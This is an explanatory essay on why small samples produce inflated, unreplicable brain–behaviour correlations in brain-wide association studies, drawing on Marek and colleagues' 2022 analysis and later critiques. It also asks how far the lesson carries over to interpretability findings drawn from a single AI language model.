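# Small samples in brain-wide association studies and single-model findings in AI interpretability

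## Brain–behaviour correlations and interpretability findings

A brain-wide association study (BWAS) correlates differences between people in brain structure or function with differences in their cognition or psychiatric symptoms. Neuroscientists hope to use such correlations to understand mental illness and to predict who will develop it. Most of these studies scanned a few dozen people. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used scans of about 50,000 people to argue that a few dozen is far too few, because nearly all the correlations are very small.

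AI interpretability researchers examine the inside of trained neural networks to explain how the networks behave. Their findings often come from one language model, a few prompts or a handful of chosen examples. These studies resemble a brain study with 25 participants, which raises the question of whether their findings are unreliable in the same way. Answering it requires some statistics and a clear account of what each kind of study is a sample of.

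### What a brain-wide association study measures

A brain-wide association study might test whether the connection between two brain regions correlates with scores on a cognitive test. A functional MRI scanner records a signal throughout the brain about once a second. The signal tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. In the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which follows American children from the age of nine or ten, each child lay in the scanner for 20 minutes with open eyes and no task. Marek and colleagues divided each child's brain into 394 regions and, for any two regions, correlated the two signals over the length of the scan. This gives one number per child for each pair, called its functional connectivity, which is high when the two signals rise and fall together.

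They then correlated this number, across all the children, with scores on a battery of cognitive tests. Researchers call the trait they compare with the brain measure, whether a test score or a symptom score, the phenotype. The finding is the correlation across children, which is easy to confuse with the correlation over time that was measured within each child.

A brain-wide study repeats the calculation for every pair of regions, which means 77,421 pairs for 394 regions. Other studies use a structural measure, such as the thickness of the cortex, instead of connectivity. A univariate analysis tests one brain measure at a time, while a multivariate analysis combines many measures into one prediction of the phenotype. A model with thousands of inputs can fit the sample by chance, so researchers use cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the sample and scoring it on the rest.

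Mapping which brain regions respond to a task differs from a BWAS. Every participant does the same thing, such as moving a finger and then resting, and the researchers test whether the average difference between the two conditions differs from zero. Each person serves as their own comparison. Variation between people, which a BWAS sets out to study, is only a nuisance in this design.

Task mapping also needs far fewer people. In *From maps to models*, Sadil and Lindquist (2026) simulated many small studies by sampling participants from the Human Connectome Project, a large American dataset of young adults. With 20 participants, a study of the motor, language or emotion task almost always detected most of the ten regions that responded most strongly in the full dataset. The social and working-memory tasks needed 40 to 60 people, and the gambling and relational-reasoning tasks 60 to 80. They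 also used task scans to predict traits such as fluid intelligence, and concluded that a stable model typically needs hundreds or thousands of people.

The reason is that the two designs are used to detect effects of different sizes. *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging* (Noble, Shearer and colleagues, 2026), a preprint covering 63 studies and 52,979 people, reports effects in standard deviations. In a typical study of psychological differences between people, more than 99% of the effects across the brain fell below 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional mark for a "small" effect. When the researchers compared connectivity during a task with connectivity at rest in the same people, nearly a quarter of the effects exceeded that mark. Whether a sample of 25 is too small therefore depends on what the researchers want to measure.

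### Sampling error and its consequences

The effect size of an association is its strength, usually measured here by the correlation *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. For example, Scott Marek puts the correlation between height and weight at 0.4 in Washington University's 2022 account of the research. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other, which is 16% for a correlation of 0.4 and 1% for a correlation of 0.1.

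Nobody can scan a whole population, so researchers estimate *r* from a sample, and two samples from the same population give different answers. This chance variation is sampling variability. Its usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. Gnambs (2023), in *A Brief Note on the Standard Error of the Pearson Correlation*, compared ten formulas for it and recommended

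standard error = (1 − *r*²) / √(*n* − 3),

where *n* is the number of people. When *r* is small, *r*² is close to zero, and in any sample of more than a couple of dozen people the 3 hardly matters. That leaves a rule simple enough to use in one's head: the standard error of a small correlation is about 1/√*n*. To halve the error, a researcher needs four times as many people.

Here is what the rule gives when the true correlation is 0.10:

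| People in the study | Standard error | Range that holds 95% of the estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.20 | −0.29 to 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 to 0.12 |

For samples of 25 people, the rule implies that 99% of estimates fall within 0.52 (2.58 standard errors) of the true value. Marek and colleagues got the same figure when they repeatedly drew samples of 25 from the ABCD brain-scan data.

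Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 and a laboratory scans 25 people. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time. Here the estimate would have to be about two standard errors from zero, or about 0.4 in either direction. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. This study's power is about 8%, and the usual target is 80%. Reaching 80% requires a true correlation 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is 1.96 to reach the significance threshold plus 0.84 so that 80% of estimates fall beyond it. Setting 2.8/√*n* equal to 0.10 gives *n* = 784.

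The low power also causes a worse problem, effect-size inflation. The laboratory's estimate is significant only if its size is at least 0.4, so every significant estimate is at least four times the size of the true correlation of 0.10, and roughly one in ten has the wrong sign. If laboratories report only their significant estimates, the published correlations will be much larger than the true one. This can happen without dishonesty or bad analysis. The inflation shrinks only slowly as power rises. In the simulated experiments of *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2014), significant estimates were still almost twice the true value at a power of about 0.2.

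Marek and colleagues count an association as replicated when a new sample of people gives a correlation with the same sign that passes the same significance threshold. A second laboratory that also scans 25 people has the same power as the first, about 8%, so it will most likely fail to replicate the association even though it is real. A failed replication of this size is weak evidence that the association doesn't exist, and better evidence that neither study could have measured it.

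All of this concerns a single pair of regions. A researcher who tests all 77,421 pairs at the 5% level should expect nearly 3,900 significant results even if no pair is related to the phenotype. Stricter thresholds remove most of these false positives, but they also require larger estimates, which lowers power further.

Small samples were normal mainly because scanning is expensive. The median dataset on OpenNeuro, a public archive of brain scans, had 23 people in September 2021. Marek and colleagues put the price of scanning at about US$1,000 an hour, so an hour each costs $25,000 for 25 people and $2.5 million for 2,500. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) allows another $500 or $1,000 per person for recruitment and testing. Few laboratories can pay this, so the large samples come from consortium datasets, which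 many sites collect or pool, such as ABCD, the UK Biobank and ENIGMA.

### What interpretability researchers look for in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. The network is made up of layers. At each layer, it has a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which the next layer uses to compute new activations. Training sets the network's weights, while the activations depend on the prompt. Researchers with access to the network can read all of these numbers exactly, but the numbers have no labels showing what they are for.

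Five terms cover most of the work:

- An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one.
- A circuit is a set of components inside the network that, according to the researchers who propose it, carry out a particular task together.
- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the network's activations.
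- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a few active features out of a large learned set, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning.
- Steering is changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs.

The induction circuit is a well-known example. Suppose a rare surname follows "Dr" early in a text, and "Dr" later appears again. One attention head passes information from each token to the next, which allows a later head to find where "Dr" last occurred and raise the probability of the surname that followed it. Researchers typically test for such a circuit by writing prompts on which the behaviour appears, disabling the head or overwriting its output, and measuring how much the model's prediction changes.

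Repeating an interpretability measurement on the same model and prompt gives the same number, apart from rounding, whereas repeating a brain scan on the same person does not. The uncertainty in an interpretability finding comes from the models and prompts that the researchers did not test.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) uses the model instance as the unit to count. An instance is one trained network with a particular architecture, initial parameters and training data. Changing any of the three produces another instance. The smallest such change is a new random seed, the number that sets the network's random starting weights and, usually, the order of its training data.

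Researchers also need to check that their method does not find structure everywhere. They can test it on a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism they are looking for, such as an untrained network with random weights. If a probe or sparse autoencoder gives equally good-looking results on the null model, its results on the trained model are not evidence of anything that model learned.

### Claims about one system and claims about systems in general

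A neuroscience study samples people, whereas an interpretability study can sample models, prompts, and the examples that researchers present as evidence. Often the study covers only one model, and the prompts may be a few variations on one template. The examples may not be a statistical sample, since a researcher who picks the clearest cases out of hundreds is selecting for strong results, much as a journal does when it publishes only significant correlations.

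Whether studying only one network is a problem depends on the claim. The claim that a particular head in a network attends to the previous token can be tested on that network alone. But the claim that language models develop such heads is about models in general, and one network is a sample of one. Trott uses two terms from psychology for this distinction, idiographic for the study of an individual case and nomothetic for the search for general laws, and argues that interpretability researchers mostly want to make general claims.

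The same issue arises with prompts within a single network. A researcher who shows that an attention head matters on 50 sentences of one form has established something about those sentences. The broader claim that the head does this job in the model covers all text where the job might come up.

Brain research also includes both kinds of claim. A surgeon who maps one patient's language areas before an operation needs data only from that patient. A brain-wide association describes how brain and behavioural differences between people correlate, so it cannot be stated for one person. Few interpretability findings have that form. The claim "Models of this kind contain an induction circuit" describes what the models have in common. That puts it closer to task mapping, which can work with 20 people, than to a BWAS.

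A neuroscientist with 25 participants can use the 1/√*n* rule to estimate roughly how wrong a correlation may be. Someone who has found a circuit in a single network has no such formula, because a sample of one contains no information about how much networks differ. The differences may be small enough that one network is sufficient or large enough to make a sample of one worthless, and the only way to find out is to run the analysis on more networks.

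## The 2022 analysis of about 50,000 people

The study by Marek and colleagues began when they failed to replicate their own result. Scott Marek was studying how cognitive ability relates to brain connectivity, and he found a significant correlation in a sample of 1,000 children but not in another 1,000. Bhandari (2022) reports in *For accuracy, brain studies of complex behavior require thousands of people* that he had thought a thousand would be "plenty big enough".

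The children came from the ABCD study. In *Breaking down the winner's curse*, a 2024 essay in The Transmitter, Marek and the 2022 paper's senior author, Nico Dosenbach, report that Marek had also averaged the connectivity maps of half the children, and that this average map matched the other half's almost perfectly. The scans were evidently good enough to show how a typical child's brain is connected. The two halves differed in their maps of how connectivity varies with intelligence from child to child.

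A sample of 1,000 children gives a precise average because the differences between the children largely cancel out. The same sample can be too small to measure a weak correlation, which depends entirely on those differences.

### The three datasets

To find out how weak such correlations usually are, the team turned to three of the largest brain-imaging datasets then available.

| Dataset | People enrolled | Ages | Resting scan per person | People in the main connectivity analyses |
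| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABCD | 11,874 | 9–10 | 20 minutes | 3,928 |
| Human Connectome Project | 1,200 | 22–35 | 60 minutes | 900 |
| UK Biobank | 35,735 | 40–69 | 6 minutes | 32,572 |

The enrolment figures add up to 48,809, which is where "about 50,000" comes from. The main connectivity analyses used about 37,400 of these people.

Most of the children excluded from the ABCD sample were excluded because of head motion. Movement in the scanner distorts measured connectivity, and children who fidget may also differ in the traits under study, so motion can create a correlation unrelated to brain organisation. Marek and colleagues discarded every moment of the scan in which a child's head moved by more than 0.08 mm and kept only children with at least eight minutes left, which removed about two-thirds of the sample. When they repeated the analysis with a looser rule that kept 9,753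 children, the correlations were in much the same range, so the strict rule doesn't explain the result.

For each child they had 41 phenotypes and other personal characteristics. They concentrated on two of these, the total score on a battery of cognitive tests and the total score on a questionnaire about psychological problems. Their brain measures were the 77,421 connections between pairs of regions and the thickness of the cortex at 59,412 points, along with coarser summaries of both. Correlating every personal characteristic with every brain measure gave about 11 million correlations.

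### The size of the correlations

Nearly all the correlations were tiny, with a median absolute value of 0.01. Only the top 1% exceeded 0.06, which corresponds to 0.36% of the variation in a phenotype. The largest correlation that also appeared in a separate group of children was 0.16, or 2.6% of the variation. Adjusting for family income, race and other social characteristics reduced the top 1% of correlations by 0.014. Smaller studies had routinely reported correlations above 0.2.

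In the Human Connectome Project data, the team correlated 86 measures of brain activation during tasks with 39 behavioural measures. The correlations were about as small as those for resting connectivity. A task can produce a large response in nearly everyone's brain even when differences in that response between people are only weakly related to their abilities.

The median of 0.01 shows that most of the true correlations are too small for even this sample to measure, not that a typical one is 0.01. With 3,928 children, the standard error is about 0.016. If every true correlation were exactly zero, half of the estimates would still be more than 0.011 from zero, so noise alone would produce about the same median. Only 1% of the estimates would be more than 0.041 from zero. The observed top 1% starts at 0.06, so at least some of the associations in it are almost certainly real.

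The same arithmetic weakens the study's evidence that its pattern is universal to brain-wide association studies with current technology. The researchers cut all three datasets to 900 people each and compared the strength of the correlations between connectivity and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The medians were 0.03 in ABCD and the Human Connectome Project and 0.02 in UK Biobank, and the top 1% started at 0.11, 0.12 and 0.09, in the same order. Marek and colleagues took this agreement across different ages and scanners as a sign of universality. But samples of 900 with no true correlations would give a median of 0.02 and a top 1% starting at 0.086.

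Three datasets of equal size will have similar distributions of effect sizes if the associations are only noise. Thirion, a specialist in brain-imaging statistics, makes this objection in general terms in his commentary *On the statistics of brain/behavior associations* (2022). He argues that most of the associations in the comparison are probably null, and that effect sizes should be compared on the ones that aren't.

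*The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging* explains that sampling error makes estimates across the brain more spread out than the true values, and that the excess spread shrinks as the sample grows. Correcting for this error therefore makes the estimated effects smaller, not larger. After making the correction in their 63 studies, Noble and colleagues still found that detecting even some of the strongest local differences between people takes more than 500 participants.

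Imprecise measurement, by contrast, makes a correlation look weaker than it is. A measure's reliability is how well two measurements of the same person agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Marek and colleagues put the reliability of ABCD connectivity at 0.48 and that of the cognitive battery at 0.90, which gives a factor of 0.66. Perfect measurement would therefore raise a correlation of 0.06 to about 0.09, and one of 0.16 to about 0.24, but most associations would still be far weaker than the published ones. Measuring cortical thickness more precisely would change its correlations with behaviour very little, since its reliability is already above 0.96, and those correlations were no stronger than those of connectivity.

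### Why small studies reported large correlations

If true correlations are this small, the larger ones in the literature need explaining. Marek and colleagues simulated what many independent laboratories would find by treating the 3,928 children as the whole population and drawing random samples of 16 sizes, from 25 children to 3,928. They drew 1,000 samples at each size, with replacement, so the same child could appear more than once in a sample. Each sample represented one laboratory's study.

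With a 99% range of plus or minus 0.52 at 25 children, a laboratory could find a strong correlation in either direction. The researchers illustrated this with two of the most extreme draws for the default mode network, a set of regions that tend to be active when a person is at rest. The network's correlation with the phenotype was significantly positive in one draw and significantly negative in the other.

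A connection whose true correlation with cognitive ability was 0.06 would rank near the top 1% by strength. A study with 25 participants needs an estimate of about 0.40 for significance, so it could report this connection as significant only if it overestimated the size of the correlation more than sixfold. About 6% of such studies would do so, hardly more than the 5% that would find a significant result if there were no association. In roughly one in five of that 6%, the estimate would have the wrong sign.

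A researcher who knows that brain-wide studies involve thousands of tests will want a stricter threshold. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For 77,421 connections this gives a threshold of about 0.00000065, which makes even one false positive unlikely but raises the smallest correlation that a laboratory can report:

| People in the study | Smallest significant correlation, one test | Overestimate if the true value is 0.06 | Smallest significant correlation, corrected for 77,421 tests | Overestimate if the true value is 0.06 |
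| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.40 | 6.6 times | 0.82 | 14 times |
| 100 | 0.20 | 3.3 times | 0.47 | 8 times |
| 500 | 0.09 | 1.5 times | 0.22 | 3.7 times |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | none required | 0.16 | 2.6 times |
| 4,000 | 0.03 | none required | 0.08 | 1.3 times |
| 9,500 | 0.02 | none required | 0.05 | none required |

Marek complained to Bhandari that the literature contains correlations of 0.8. If a laboratory scans 25 people and corrects properly for 77,421 tests, correlations smaller than that will not reach statistical significance.

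Marek and colleagues call this the underpowered BWAS paradox. The stricter a small study's threshold for significance, the more it exaggerates the associations it reports, and the less likely they are to replicate. The problem persisted in samples of 1,000. Half of the significant associations at that size were at least double their full-sample value, and the studies missed between 75% and 100% of the associations that were significant in the full sample. When the researchers split the children into halves of 1,964, the strongest 1% of correlations in one half were still inflated by 0.07 on average, or 78%. With a looser threshold, studies exaggerate less and detect more of the real associations, but more of their significant estimates have the wrong sign.

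Thirion writes that researchers shouldn't use the looser threshold, the 5% level without correction, because it produces an unacceptable share of false discoveries. He is right about false discoveries, but the paradox still holds. In a small sample, no threshold gives both few false positives and accurate estimates, because the sample contains too little information.

Publishing every estimate, significant or not, would remove the selection that causes the inflation. Dosenbach told Bhandari that pooling all the data from many small studies, including the null results, would probably come close to the right answer.

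A single laboratory can also check its own estimates with cross-validation. *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* reports such a test on body mass index. In small samples, the ordinary estimates were much too large and the cross-validated ones were negative, which indicates that the fitted relationship did not hold in new people. Several hundred participants could be enough for accurate estimates if the true association was large. Body mass index is a physical trait, so that number may not apply to cognition or psychiatric symptoms.

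### How many people it takes

Marek and colleagues also estimated how often a significant correlation in one sample would also be significant in a second sample of the same size. With fewer than 500 people in each sample and a 5% significance threshold, this happened about 5% of the time. A second sample would pass that threshold 5% of the time even if there were no association, or half as often if the sign also had to match. With 1,964 people in each sample, the rate rose to 25%.

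The paper then gives the sample size needed for 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.06. A single test needs 2,200 people, which is close to the 2,178 given by the rule of 2.8 standard errors, (2.8/0.06)². After the correction for 77,421 tests, an estimate must be about 5 standard errors from zero to be significant, so 80% power requires a true correlation 5.8 standard errors from zero. That takes about 9,400 people, close to the paper's figure of 9,500.

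These figures are for one connection at a time. Combining many connections into one prediction gives stronger associations, and researchers have separately disputed whether a few hundred people are then enough.

The main technical challenge to the single-connection results implies that they were too optimistic. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, applied the same resampling procedure to random numbers. They simulated 1,000 people, each with 1,225 brain connections and one behavioural score that was independent of the connections, so every true correlation was zero. At the 5% threshold, 5% of the "significant" correlations should be significant again in a new sample. When they drew resamples of 1,000 from the simulated people, 63% were significant again.

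This happens because the resamples are drawn from the original sample and so carry over its chance error. With 1,000 people, the standard error is about 0.032, so a correlation is significant if it is more than about 0.062 from zero. The largest correlation in the simulation was 0.11, purely by chance. Estimates from new samples of 1,000 people would scatter around the true value of zero, but estimates from resamples of the original 1,000 scatter around 0.11, and more than nine in ten of them are significant. Even a correlation that was barely significant in the original sample is significant again in about half of the resamples.

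The problem grows with the size of the resample relative to the original sample. The variance of the resampled estimates is the sum of two parts, one from drawing the original sample and one from drawing the resample. The two parts are equal when the resample is as large as the original, so the variance is double what it should be, but the original sample adds only a tenth to the variance when the resample is one-tenth as large. Burns and colleagues recommend drawing resamples no larger than about 10% of the full dataset.

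Because some brain–behaviour associations are real, Burns and colleagues followed the pure-noise simulation with one that had 54,778 null correlations and 500 real ones, and they varied the size of the real ones. Resampling overestimated power when the original sample's true power was low, and slightly underestimated it when true power was high. This is a problem for users of the method, who need to know that their sample has high power before they can trust its estimate of that power. The bias again largely disappeared with small resamples.

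Marek and colleagues had estimated a power of about 68% for the full ABCD sample of 3,928, with correction for multiple tests. Their estimate was only about 1% for samples of 4,000 drawn from the 32,572 people in UK Biobank, about 12% of that dataset. Burns and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the resampling bias. They conclude that replicating univariate associations across the brain takes tens of thousands of people, rather than the thousands estimated in the 2022 study.

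The comparison is imperfect because UK Biobank participants are decades older than those in ABCD, took a different cognitive test and were scanned for only six minutes. Their connectivity measure is also less reliable (0.39, against 0.48 in ABCD), but that should lower the correlations by only about a tenth, which is far too little to reduce power from 68% to 1%. Differences in age and testing might explain some of the rest of the drop, though the bias seems the likelier explanation for most of it.

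The critique undermines the estimates from large resamples, most clearly the 68% figure. The 25% replication rate at 1,964 people is also doubtful, because pure noise appeared to replicate more than 10% of the time in the simulation by Burns and colleagues.

It does not affect the 2022 study's main findings. The small correlations come from the full samples, without resampling. The range of plus or minus 0.52 comes from samples of 25, far below the 10% limit, and the standard-error formula gives the same range. The sixfold inflation follows from arithmetic.

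The figures of 2,200 and 9,500 people don't depend on resampling either, but they do assume a correlation of 0.06. That value marks the strongest 1% of correlations in a single sample, and the strongest estimates in any sample tend to be too high. If the true correlation is 0.04, a study would need about 4,900 people for one test and about 21,000 after correction, so the formula can give tens of thousands without the resampling argument. For a true correlation of 0.16, the largest that replicated, it gives about 300 and 1,300.

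The estimates of "thousands" and "tens of thousands" therefore apply to different associations. Burns and colleagues accept that the very strongest associations may replicate well with 4,000 people, but deny that the average one would. They limit their conclusion to univariate studies that test the whole brain, and suggest ways to reduce the number of people needed, such as choosing a few regions in advance or averaging connections within a network.

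Marek and colleagues do not appear to have replied in print. The critique does not conflict with their practical advice to use larger samples.

### A failed replication from 2026

In *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues (2026) retested a typical small study. In 2013, Gao and colleagues had scanned 71 people at rest and reported nine correlations between brain networks and personality. They divided the brain into 90 regions and calculated, for example, how often each region lies on the shortest path between two others. This number was higher for both amygdalae, which are involved in emotion, in people who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency towards negative emotions. Measures of other regions correlated with extraversion.

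Jajcay and colleagues had scans and personality scores for 84 people. None of the nine correlations replicated, and seven had the opposite sign. For the left amygdala, the correlation with neuroticism went from 0.38 to −0.12.

The original analysis makes this unsurprising. It tested five measures for each of 90 regions against two personality traits, 900 tests in all, and counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than once in 90 tests. That threshold would yield about ten false positives if there were no real correlations. Gao and colleagues reported nine correlations, eight for single regions and one for the whole network. None would have been significant with the threshold corrected for 900 tests.

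When Jajcay and colleagues applied the lenient rule to their own data, they found seven significant correlations for the same two traits, none of them among the original nine. For three other traits, 15 of 1,350 tests were significant, or exactly one in 90. None of these correlations survived correction either.

The original numbers show the effect-size inflation. With 71 people and the one-in-90 rule, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.31 to be significant. The nine that Gao and colleagues reported ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 in absolute value. Any real correlation among them could have been reported only if its estimate passed that threshold.

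Jajcay and colleagues calculated that their failed replication, with 84 participants, had 75% to 95% power to detect correlations as large as the original ones. For a true correlation of 0.10, its power was only about 5%. The result is therefore good evidence against personality correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 in these regions, but almost no evidence about correlations of the size that large datasets lead us to expect. They say that they haven't disproved a link between personality and brain connectivity, and that any link may be subtler than the earlier reports suggested.

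Two further points limit the comparison. The replication used a different personality questionnaire, whose scales correlate strongly with the original ones but aren't identical. The team also collected and analysed its data before the 2022 study appeared, several years before publication, so the paper isn't evidence that researchers were still designing studies this way in 2026.

### Studies that the result does not cover

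Marek and colleagues coined the term "brain-wide association study" partly to specify which studies they were criticising. In a section on why small samples remain important, they report that an average map of brain connectivity is accurate with 25 people. They also exempt studies of brain lesions, studies of interventions such as drugs or surgery, and studies that scan the same person repeatedly. In these designs, something changes the brain or each person serves as their own comparison, and the effects are often large enough to detect with a small sample. For rare conditions, a large sample is impossible.

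Many readers missed the distinction. Marek and Dosenbach recall in The Transmitter that people most often asked how they could say that all functional MRI studies are wrong. Before publication, some prominent collaborators had asked for their names to be removed because they didn't want to be associated with the message. According to *Commentary on Ooi et al. 2025*, the public discussion soon narrowed to the idea that small brain-wide association studies are essentially doomed.

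The message was also less new than the reaction suggests. Thirion points out that the effect of sample size is elementary statistics, and that brain-imaging researchers had published the same warnings years before. Marek and Dosenbach themselves cite one from 2009. Thirion credits the 2022 paper with making the warnings impossible to overlook, which seems fair.

Since then, some researchers have built larger and better-designed datasets, while others have instead turned to small studies with tasks, interventions or many scans of each person. In *Population Neuroscience 3.0*, a review since revised, Zhou and Zuo (2022) hope to reconcile the two approaches. Soon after Marek and Dosenbach's 2022 study came out, a reviewer cited it in telling them that the sample in their grant proposal was too small. They had proposed to study patients before and after brain surgery, which is one of the designs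 they had exempted.

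## The dispute over whether a few hundred people can be enough

Marek and colleagues ran multivariate analyses and concluded that these also need thousands of people to be reproducible. Their critics mostly accepted the conclusion about single measures but disputed the one about multivariate prediction.

### Combining many connections into one prediction

For the multivariate analyses, the team used two matched halves of the ABCD sample, with 1,964 children in each. In the first half, they reduced the 77,421 connections to a much smaller number of components, each a pattern of connections that vary together from child to child. They kept enough components to cover half of the variation in connectivity. A regression method then gave each component a weight, chosen to bring the weighted sum close to the children's test scores:

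predicted score = *w*₁ × component 1 + *w*₂ × component 2 + …

The researchers then calculated the same components for the children in the second half, applied the weights unchanged, and correlated the predicted scores with the real ones to get the out-of-sample correlation. The in-sample correlation is the same calculation for the children whose data determined the weights.

Combining measures helps because the components are uncorrelated, so the shares of variation they account for add up. Ten components that each correlate 0.1 with a test score each account for 1% of its variation and together account for 10%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.32. Testing the combined prediction also takes only one significance test, whereas testing every connection separately takes 77,421.

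Chance correlations add up in the same way. If a test score has nothing to do with the brain, an ordinary regression with *k* components and *n* people will still account for about *k*/(*n* − 1) of the score's variation in that sample. With 50 components and 200 people, that is 25%, or a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual scores. This is called overfitting, and it happens because the weights fit chance patterns in the sample that won't recur in other people.

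Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, give an extreme example from UK Biobank. They related white-matter scans to cognitive tests using canonical correlation analysis, which chooses weights for both the test scores and the brain measures. With 50 people, the correlation averaged 1.00 in-sample and −0.03 out-of-sample.

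Marek and colleagues had far more people and still found a large gap between in-sample and out-of-sample correlations. With nearly 2,000 children in the fitting sample, the mean correlation was 0.46 in-sample and 0.17 out-of-sample, averaged over two prediction methods, two kinds of brain measure, and both cognition and psychological problems. The best out-of-sample correlation was 0.39, for crystallized intelligence, which covers acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. The strongest single connection had a correlation of 0.16 with crystallized intelligence, so combining connections raised the share of variation explained from 2.6% to 15%. Cognitive scores were easier to predict than symptom scores, and connectivity predicted both better than cortical thickness did.

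### The objection about cross-validation

In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (2023), Spisak, Bingel and Wager objected to the in-sample figures. Marek and colleagues had tested each model on the same children they had fitted it to, which Spisak and colleagues confirmed from the code and in discussion with the team. Overfitting inflates a correlation obtained this way, so it is not a valid estimate of an effect size. The drop from 0.46 to 0.17 therefore doesn't show that a properly conducted small study would exaggerate its result.

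A sound study would use cross-validation. A laboratory with 200 participants might split them into ten groups of 20, fit the model's weights on nine groups, predict the scores of the tenth, and repeat this until each group has been left out once. Every participant then has a prediction from a model fitted without their data.

Spisak and colleagues showed the difference on data from 1,003 people in the Human Connectome Project. When they shuffled the test scores among participants, which destroys any real association, the in-sample correlation was still about 0.5, while the cross-validated correlation was about zero at every sample size. With the real scores, cross-validated estimates agreed on average with the results in a separate replication sample, except in the smallest samples, where they were slightly too low.

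They then asked how many people a study needs. At each sample size from 25 to about 500, they drew 100 pairs of non-overlapping samples, one for discovery and one for replication. They looked for the size at which 80% of discovery samples gave a significant cross-validated result and 80% of those results were significant again in the replication sample. They tested six phenotypes: age, overall cognitive ability, fluid intelligence, episodic memory, cognitive flexibility and inhibition (the ability to ignore distracting information).

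With the algorithm from the 2022 study, three of the six phenotypes met both criteria with fewer than 500 people. Spisak and colleagues report that age, cognitive ability and fluid intelligence needed 250 to 350 people for replication and 375 to 400 for power. They also applied ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so limits how closely a model can fit noise, to a different measure of connectivity, the correlation between two regions after removing what both share with the other regions. With these changes, five of the six phenotypes met the criteria with between 75 and 500 people. Cognitive ability needed only 75 for replication and 100 for power. The sixth phenotype, inhibition, replicated with 375 people but didn't reach 80% power with 500.

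These numbers count the discovery sample only. A replication sample of the same size doubles the total.

Spisak and colleagues also calculated the required sample directly from the effect size. For an 80% chance of a significant replication, 801 people are needed if a model explains 1% of the variation in a phenotype, and 399 if it explains 2%. The calculation in their supplement starts from the correlation observed in the discovery sample and allows for chance error in both samples, so the expected gap between the two results is √2 standard errors. For an 80% chance that the replication is significant in the predicted direction, the original correlation must be about 1.64 + 0.84 × √2 = 2.83 standard errors from zero. Setting 2.83/√*n* equal to 0.10, the correlation that corresponds to 1% of the variation, gives about 800 people, and a correlation of 0.14, or 2% of the variation, gives about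 400. If the true effect were known in advance, 616 and 307 people would be enough.

The calculation takes the model's accuracy as given, but that accuracy depends on how many people the researchers used to fit the model. A model that explains 2% of the variation when fitted to 2,000 people may explain much less when fitted to 399, because its weights are noisier.

### The reply and the ABCD data

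The 2022 team replied in the same issue of *Nature* (Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues, 2023). They ran the critics' code on the larger and more varied ABCD sample, predicting each of 32 cognitive and mental health phenotypes first from connectivity and then from cortical thickness, for a total of 64 analyses.

| People in the fitting sample | Share of the 64 analyses that replicated |
| --- | --- |
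| 75 | none |
| 500 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 31% |

At 1,000 people, 44% of the connectivity analyses and 19% of the cortical thickness analyses replicated. A study of 500 people would miss more than half of the associations that replicate at 1,000. The strongest association, between connectivity and cognitive ability, needed 200 people for fitting and another 200 for testing, compared with 75 for each in the Human Connectome Project. Out-of-sample accuracy for cognitive ability was about 40% lower than in that dataset, and ridge regression no longer outperformed the original algorithm.

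Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues argue that Spisak and colleagues chose favourable cases. Five of their six phenotypes were cognitive scores that correlate with one another, and the sixth was age, which is not a complex behaviour. Their participants were all scanned at one site on a single scanner, whereas the ABCD children were scanned at 21 sites on scanners from three manufacturers. Spisak and colleagues had themselves warned that their results came from a few phenotypes in a high-quality dataset and "should not be overgeneralized".

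The reply points out that a cross-validated correlation is already an out-of-sample estimate, so it should agree with the correlation in the replication sample. Cross-validation gives a more accurate estimate of how well a model predicts, but it doesn't make the model any better at predicting new people. When Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues scored ridge regression on the people used to fit it, they found as much overfitting as with their own method.

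They also doubt that cross-validation has protected the literature. Published multivariate correlations mostly range from 0.25 to 0.9 and fall as samples grow. This pattern resembles the inflated in-sample results more than the out-of-sample ones, even though cross-validation is supposed to be standard. One reason may be that researchers try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best cross-validated score. The reply cites a competition to identify autism from brain scans, in which cross-validated scores kept improving as researchers spent more time with the data. The models with the best cross-validated scores did worse on data the organisers had held back.

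Spisak and colleagues simulated the effect of publishing only significant results. With ridge regression and fewer than 500 people, this inflated the correlations by less than 10% for every phenotype except inhibition. But they had chosen their method in advance and deliberately avoided trying others, so the simulation provides little evidence about laboratories that search for the best model.

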